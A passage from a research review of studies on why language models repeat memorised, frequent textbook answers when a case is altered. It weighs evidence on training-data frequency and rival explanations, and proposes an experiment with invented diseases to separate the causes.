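In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) changed the evidence given to five trading systems built on GPT-4o but kept the company and period the same. The tests covered ten well-known stocks in 2022 and 2023. The researchers removed or rewrote news, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and changed financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, and the researchers conclude that the systems were reciting memorised patterns. That may be partly right, but they don't report how many predictions should have changed.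 A sensible trader might keep the same position after losing one news item, so the figures don't measure how often the systems gave a familiar answer.

A model can also remember an outcome without its forecast being any better for it. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 dated questions in *FinCutBench* to estimate when each model's financial knowledge runs out. They then asked for the earnings per share of 50 US companies. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the reported figure 87.3% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to fade, and 31.3% of the time for results published after it had run out.

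The researchers also asked for forecasts of the same quarters, based on documents from before each quarter began. Sol's errors roughly doubled in the later period, but an older model used as a control got worse by about as much, so the later quarters were probably just harder to predict. Three other recent models did not differ significantly from the control either. With only 50 companies, the test could have missed a small effect.

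By contrast, in a separate task that involved ranking 30 US assets by expected return, all four models did worse relative to the control after their knowledge cutoffs, although for three of them this later period covered only three months. The models showed no clear average decline on Chinese assets.

### Recalling a fact and recalling a method

A remembered share price is useful only for questions about that company and date. It usually makes those answers more accurate, so the model's score may overstate its skill at forecasting. A remembered method applies to thousands of problems with different numbers, and it produces a wrong answer when a condition it depends on changes. GPT-4o's recall of the S&P 500 is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept the project with reversed cash flows.

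The better evidence on how models choose methods comes from mathematics. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 difficult problems and found that every model tested did worse when the change was substantial. Many errors came from applying a technique learned in training without checking whether it still suited the problem. Showing a model the original problem and its solution could make this worse. A finance test could likewise show the model a worked solution for the ordinary project before presenting the reversed one.

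Researchers can keep a model from relying on remembered facts by testing it only on events from after its training data ends. They can also train a model on text up to a chosen year, as *DatedGPT* (2026) does. Training data that ends in 2014 can't include share prices from 2015, so a model trained on it is a control much like Luchins's participants who had never practised the water-jar formula. But finance textbooks from any recent decade contain the rule about internal rates of return, so changing the cut-off year wouldn't produce a model that had never learned it.

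## Whether the frequency of textbook cases in training data explains the errors

Soffer and colleagues blamed heavily repeated training examples for the errors in medical ethics, and Chen and colleagues blamed learned associations for those in diagnosis. John and colleagues suspected that old judgments outweigh a new statute. These are all versions of the hypothesis that the more often a case and its answer appear together in training text, the stronger the evidence needed to make a model give a different one.

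The hypothesis is hard to test because the developers of the leading models don't disclose their training text. Most of the direct evidence comes from smaller open models and is mainly about capital cities, riddles and invented people.

### The hypothesis in odds

Suppose a model is choosing between two diagnoses and, before considering the decisive finding, judges the familiar one 50 times as likely as its rival. The finding is 100 times as common in patients with the rival disease as in patients with the familiar one. By Bayes' rule, the model should divide the 50-to-1 odds by 100, which leaves odds of 1 to 2 and lowers the probability of the familiar diagnosis to 33%. If the model underweights the finding and divides by only 10, the odds are 5 to 1. The probability of the familiar diagnosis then falls only to 83%, and the model gives the wrong answer.

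| Starting odds for the familiar diagnosis | True strength of the finding | Weight the model gives it | Familiar diagnosis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 33% |
| 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 83% |
| 500 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 83% |
| Any | Rules the diagnosis out | Full | 0% |

The second and third rows end at the same 83% for different reasons. In one the model discounts the finding, and in the other it starts out too sure of the familiar diagnosis. A wrong answer alone can't show which of these happened, so it helps to write the two parts separately:

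odds afterwards = starting odds ÷ Lʷ

Here L is the true strength of the finding and w is the weight the model gives it. A model with w = 1 uses the finding fully, and one with w = 0 ignores it. In the second row w is 0.5, because 100^0.5 = 10. Frequent textbook cases in the training data could raise the starting odds, lower w, or do both.

If the familiar disease really is 50 times as common among patients like this one, 50 to 1 is the right place to start. Even after seeing the finding, a doctor should keep a diagnosis with a one-in-three chance on the list. But authors don't write about diseases in proportion to how often doctors see them. If the true odds were 5 to 1 and the model had learned 50 to 1 from textbooks, the finding should have lowered the probability of the familiar diagnosis to about 5%, not 33%.

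A fact that rules out an answer should override any starting odds in its favor. In the Chinese logging case, the volume felled was below the legal threshold, so the defendant could not be guilty, even if every similar defendant in the training text was. A model could reasonably keep the familiar answer only if it suspected that the stated volume was a mistake, as it might suspect that a riddle had been misquoted. If the starting odds of guilt were 50 to 1, guilt would be the better guess only if the model expected such a mistake in more than 2% of guilty cases (50 × 0.02 = 1).

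### Frequency and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more of these documents, and they report causal evidence for this as well as a correlation. The study shows that frequency affects whether a model can recall a fact, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to keep giving that fact when a question contradicts it.

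In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model would do better when the task and the answer are common in text, because it learns by predicting the next word, and they found that it did. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did much better than its predecessors on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the task or answer was probable.

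Wu and colleagues tested something closer to altered cases in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They changed the assumptions behind standard tasks, for example by rotating the directions in a spatial problem. Models did substantially worse on the changed versions, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 mostly passed a separate check that it understood the new assumptions, so misunderstanding can't explain all of its errors. But a changed task may also be harder for reasons unrelated to training text.

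*Cross-Care* (2024) compared how diseases appear in the Pile, a large open collection of training text, with how common they are in reality. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, built on this work by counting medical abbreviations in three open collections. For each model they tested, accuracy on an abbreviation rose with its frequency in the training text, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) wrong. The abbreviation appears 10,766 times in a set of hospital discharge notes, but only about 12 times with that meaning in the Dolma collection.

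Jia and colleagues also tested 12 disputed medical claims, such as the claim that magnets relieve arthritis. In Dolma, 66% of the documents that took a side on magnets supported the claim, and none of the three models with open training data denied it. Across the 12 claims, the models' answers followed the share of supporting documents more closely than their number. This fits the idea that the odds of a model giving one answer over another depend on how the text divides between them, but 12 claims provide only weak evidence.

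### Counting facts and contradicting them

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the hypothesis in *LMEnt*. They labelled every person, place and thing in English Wikipedia, including many that appear only as "he" or "the team", and then trained small models, with up to a billion weights, on the text. The labels let them count how often two of them, such as France and Paris, occur in the same passage.

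They then contradicted facts the model had learned. They wrote "The capital of France is Rome", followed by "The capital of France is", and counted an answer of "Rome" as a success. Early in training, success rates ranged from 58% to 78%. After roughly one pass through the text, the model had become less likely to give the contradicting answer for facts whose subject and answer often appeared together than for rarer facts.

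This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the model was also less likely to adopt a false answer that often appeared with the subject, which is harder to explain. If frequency only set the starting odds, the model should have adopted such an answer more easily. Perhaps it had already learned a different relation between the two, such as that Lyon is a city in France but not its capital.

The counts come from natural text, so frequent facts may differ from rare ones in ways besides frequency. It is also reasonable for a model to reject the claim that Rome is the capital of France, because the claim is false, whereas the new fact in an altered case is true.

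The evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran a similar test with 47,299 false statements about the capitals of 218 countries. Seventeen of 31 models kept to their memorised answer more often when the country's name was common in text, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, and Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that they may have learned even rare facts so thoroughly that frequency no longer matters. If so, results from small models may not apply to the leading ones. The study also measured frequency only roughly, by counting how often each country's name appears in general text rather than how often it appears with the capital.

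The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When the false statement stayed the same, replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points, which a single fixed set of starting odds can't explain.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found almost no resistance when a model read one contrary source. Four of the five models followed the source 96.7% to 100% of the time on facts they held with low certainty, and 94.0% to 98.7% of the time on facts they held with high certainty. The lower rates for high-certainty facts fit the hypothesis, but the difference is tiny. Molfetta and colleagues found a similar result when models followed misleading versions of EU laws.

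### Changing the frequency

Researchers have to vary frequency to show that it causes the preference. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* with 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared four facts, and a fifth fact distinguished them. The researchers further trained three existing models on text about these people, varying how much more often the text linked one of the shared facts to one person than to the other. They measured how strongly that fact led the model to favour one person.

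| Model | No imbalance | A quarter | Half | Three quarters | Full imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

The preference grew with the imbalance in all three models, which is good evidence that repetition in training can create such a preference. The effect was roughly ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. The figures are differences in average log-probability, so they don't translate into error rates. The experiment also doesn't measure how much evidence would overcome the preference, so the second half of the hypothesis remains untested.

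A strong association can lead a model to the wrong answer, but it doesn't always do so. In one question about real musicians, the description mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, and then states a fact that rules out Clapton. The model still chose Clapton. In a related test on questions about scientists, Tong and colleagues blanked out one familiar phrase at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved. The average shift was 0.453 in questions the model had got wrong and 0.500 in questions it had got right. Because the phrases had a similar effect in both groups, errors must also depend on how well the models used the rest of the question.

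Fascendini and colleagues tested how remembering a riddle relates to solving an altered version of it. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that recalled the text better solved the original more often and the altered version less often. For each standard deviation increase in recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original and fell by 24% on the altered riddle. That fall would take a model from a 50% chance of solving the altered riddle to about 43%.

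This is the best evidence that familiarity with a particular question makes its altered version harder. But recall is only a proxy for how often a riddle appears in training data, and a model that can recite a riddle is also more likely to treat the altered version as a misquotation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini did far better on the altered versions, so weaker recall doesn't explain its advantage.

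*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original one. Three open models showed no preference for the original solution. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because it is unknown whether the models had seen the puzzles in training.

### When frequency helps with the exception

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question contains only the two names and a description that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can't be Einstein, so the answer is Enrico Fermi. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

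The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately, a control that most tests of altered cases lack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low reasoning setting, answered both of these questions correctly for 76% of the pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors, so most of its errors can't be explained by not knowing the facts.

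All eight model settings made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if models simply favoured the name they had seen most. Claude's error rate at the low setting was 17.4% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34.2% otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from links between a person and a particular award, institution or field. That is plausible, and Gottesman and colleagues found that how often a subject and answer appear together predicts accuracy better than the subject's popularity does. But Hu and colleagues didn't measure those links in training text.

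Fame could also help a model answer correctly, because its training data contains more facts about famous people, including ones that rule them out as the answer. The same could happen in medicine. Textbooks that cover a disease at length also describe its exceptions and look-alikes, so a model might be both more likely to favor that diagnosis at first and better at recognizing the finding that should rule it out.

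The mathematical argument in the same paper doesn't settle the question. Its main theorem, that the more frequent association wins, assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. That assumption sets w to zero in the formula above, so the conclusion follows almost automatically. Hu and colleagues also describe a more realistic version, in which evidence can change the odds by a limited factor, but someone would have to measure that limit.

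For many drugs, training text covers the general rule far better than the exceptions. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) checked whether Wikipedia and abstracts of medical papers name the conditions that each of 574 drugs treats and the conditions that make it unsafe. Together, the two sources named 29.0% of the uses and 15.9% of the contraindications. Official US drug labels showed no such gap.

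Models were also worse at identifying contraindications than uses. On five-option questions, where guessing would score 20%, Qwen2.5-14B chose the right use 49.8% of the time and the right contraindication 27.2% of the time. When a passage in the prompt named the condition, the average accuracy of three other models rose by 14.2 percentage points on contraindications and 11.1 on uses. This suggests that models can use warnings when the prompt includes them.

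A model with this gap would fail an altered case because its training data included too little about the exception, even if it had no bias toward the usual treatment. The question would state the patient's condition, but the model wouldn't have learned that it mattered. Rayeed and colleagues call the link to training text a correlation, and mentions alone can't explain the gap. Even among facts mentioned in Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.2% on uses and 40.0% on contraindications.

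### Rival explanations

There is fairly strong evidence that repetition in training data makes a model favor the repeated answer. But the evidence that repetition makes a model keep giving that answer despite a decisive fact against it comes mainly from small models and riddles, and none of these studies measured this effect on a professional case. Four other explanations could account for some of the same errors.

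Some errors may occur because the model overlooks the changed detail. If so, errors should be more common when the question is long or the detail is buried, and less common when the detail comes last or appears twice. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models relied on memorised answers more often as the text that contradicted them grew longer. In over a third of its MedEinst errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive finding. However, this explanation seems less likely for altered riddles, which are usually a sentence or two long, and for altered puzzles, where Qwen3-32B's early reasoning nearly always reflected the new facts.

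Overlooking a detail and the frequency of textbook cases can also combine to cause an error. A model may miss the young man's past blood clot, then diagnose a collapsed lung because the rest of his story fits a textbook case that is common in its training data. Frequency would then explain only which wrong answer the model gave.

Alternatively, the model may settle on an answer immediately and then write reasoning to fit it. More reasoning would then add justification without removing errors. Two findings fit this explanation. When Malek and colleagues tested altered puzzles, they found assumptions or steps from the original solution in most of the cases they examined. Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell when Jang and colleagues switched reasoning on.

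The results for scientists are less favourable to this explanation. A higher reasoning setting cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, although GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly. Some models can evidently use the extra steps to correct a first guess. The explanation also doesn't account for the source of that guess, and the frequency of textbook cases in training data is an obvious candidate.

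The cause might instead be post-training, if developers reward the answer that graders expect. A base model and its post-trained version learn from the same pre-training text, so a large difference between them would point to post-training. When Fouilhé and colleagues compared the two on their set of false statements, post-training made Qwen3 models give the memorised answer 12.7 points less often on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give it 20.9 points more often. Post-training clearly matters, but it doesn't push every model towards the familiar answer.

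Post-training can't have caused the bias toward guilty verdicts in the Chinese criminal cases, because both models tested were base models. It is a more plausible cause of the errors in the transfusion case, because developers may have rewarded models for putting a child's safety first. Testing a base model and its post-trained version on that case would help show whether post-training is responsible.

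Finally, the rule may be too complex for the model to apply. If so, errors should increase with the number of conditions in the rule, even when the rule is invented and has no textbook answer. This explanation fits the failures on invented statutes, but it can't explain why a model would override parents who have already agreed.

Hu and colleagues found errors on even simpler problems. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models said to walk, though the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong option, Claude got 16.2% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Gemini 3.6% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Complexity is unlikely to have caused these errors. They seem to come from familiar associations, such as the one between short distances and walking, but the researchers chose the tempting options from a dataset of word associations and didn't count how often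 those associations appear in training text.

### An experiment to separate the causes

New questions can exclude memorised answers. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, and some of the models' answers could not have followed from the altered text. The models might have memorised the published answers or guessed from better-known languages, and the paper proposes writing new puzzles in extinct languages to find out. New puzzles still wouldn't show the effect of frequency, because nobody would have varied it. An experiment could do both by teaching a model invented diseases, much as Tong and colleagues taught it invented people:

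1. Invent 200 pairs of diseases that share most of their symptoms. In each pair, one finding separates the two diseases. Set its strength at 2 to 1, 10 to 1 or 100 to 1, or make it rule one disease out.
2. Continue the training of an open base model on text about these diseases. Describe the standard case of the first disease 10 times for some pairs and 100 or 1,000 times for others, in varied wording. Keep the number of passages that explain the decisive finding the same for every pair.
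3. Ask about the decisive finding on its own, and set aside any pair for which the model doesn't know what it means.
4. State in each question that the two diseases are equally common at this clinic. The model then has no sound reason to carry over the odds from its training text.
5. Measure the model's odds between the two diagnoses without the finding and again with it, and calculate w.

The weight comes from rearranging the earlier formula:

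w = log(odds before ÷ odds after) ÷ log L

If a finding with a strength of 100:1 lowers the odds from 50:1 to 5:1, w is log 10 ÷ log 100, or 0.5. When a finding rules a disease out, L is infinite and the formula doesn't work, so the researcher would instead count how often the model still gives that diagnosis.

If repeating standard cases in training only makes the model too sure at the start, the starting odds will rise with the number of those cases and w will stay the same. If repetition makes the model discount evidence, w will fall as the number rises. If neither changes, frequency isn't the cause in that model.

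The same diseases can test the rival explanations:

| Change to the test | Explanation it tests | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Move the finding from the middle of a long record to the last line | Overlooked detail | Fewer errors, however often the model saw the standard case |
| Make the model weigh each finding before it names a disease | Rationalised first guess | Fewer errors than when it names a disease first and then explains |
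| Ask the same questions before and after post-training | Reward for the expected answer | Errors appear or increase after post-training |
| Make the diagnosis depend on one, two or three conditions | Rule too complex | More errors with each condition, including for rarely seen diseases |

More than one of these results could be true. The most informative outcome would be an interaction, for example if burying the finding did much more harm after 1,000 standard cases than after 10.

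A copy of the model trained without the standard cases would serve as the control, like Luchins's participants who skipped the practice. The researcher should also use several models, because the effect varied so much in the experiment by Tong and colleagues.

A cheaper study could use OLMo-2, whose training text is public. Rayeed and colleagues propose counting how often the text states each drug fact. A researcher could also count the passages that link sudden chest pain in a young man to a collapsed lung, do the same for other textbook cases, and check whether the model fails most often on altered versions of the cases that appear most often in the text. The count should include passages about exceptions, because text that mentions a disease often may also explain its exceptions more often.
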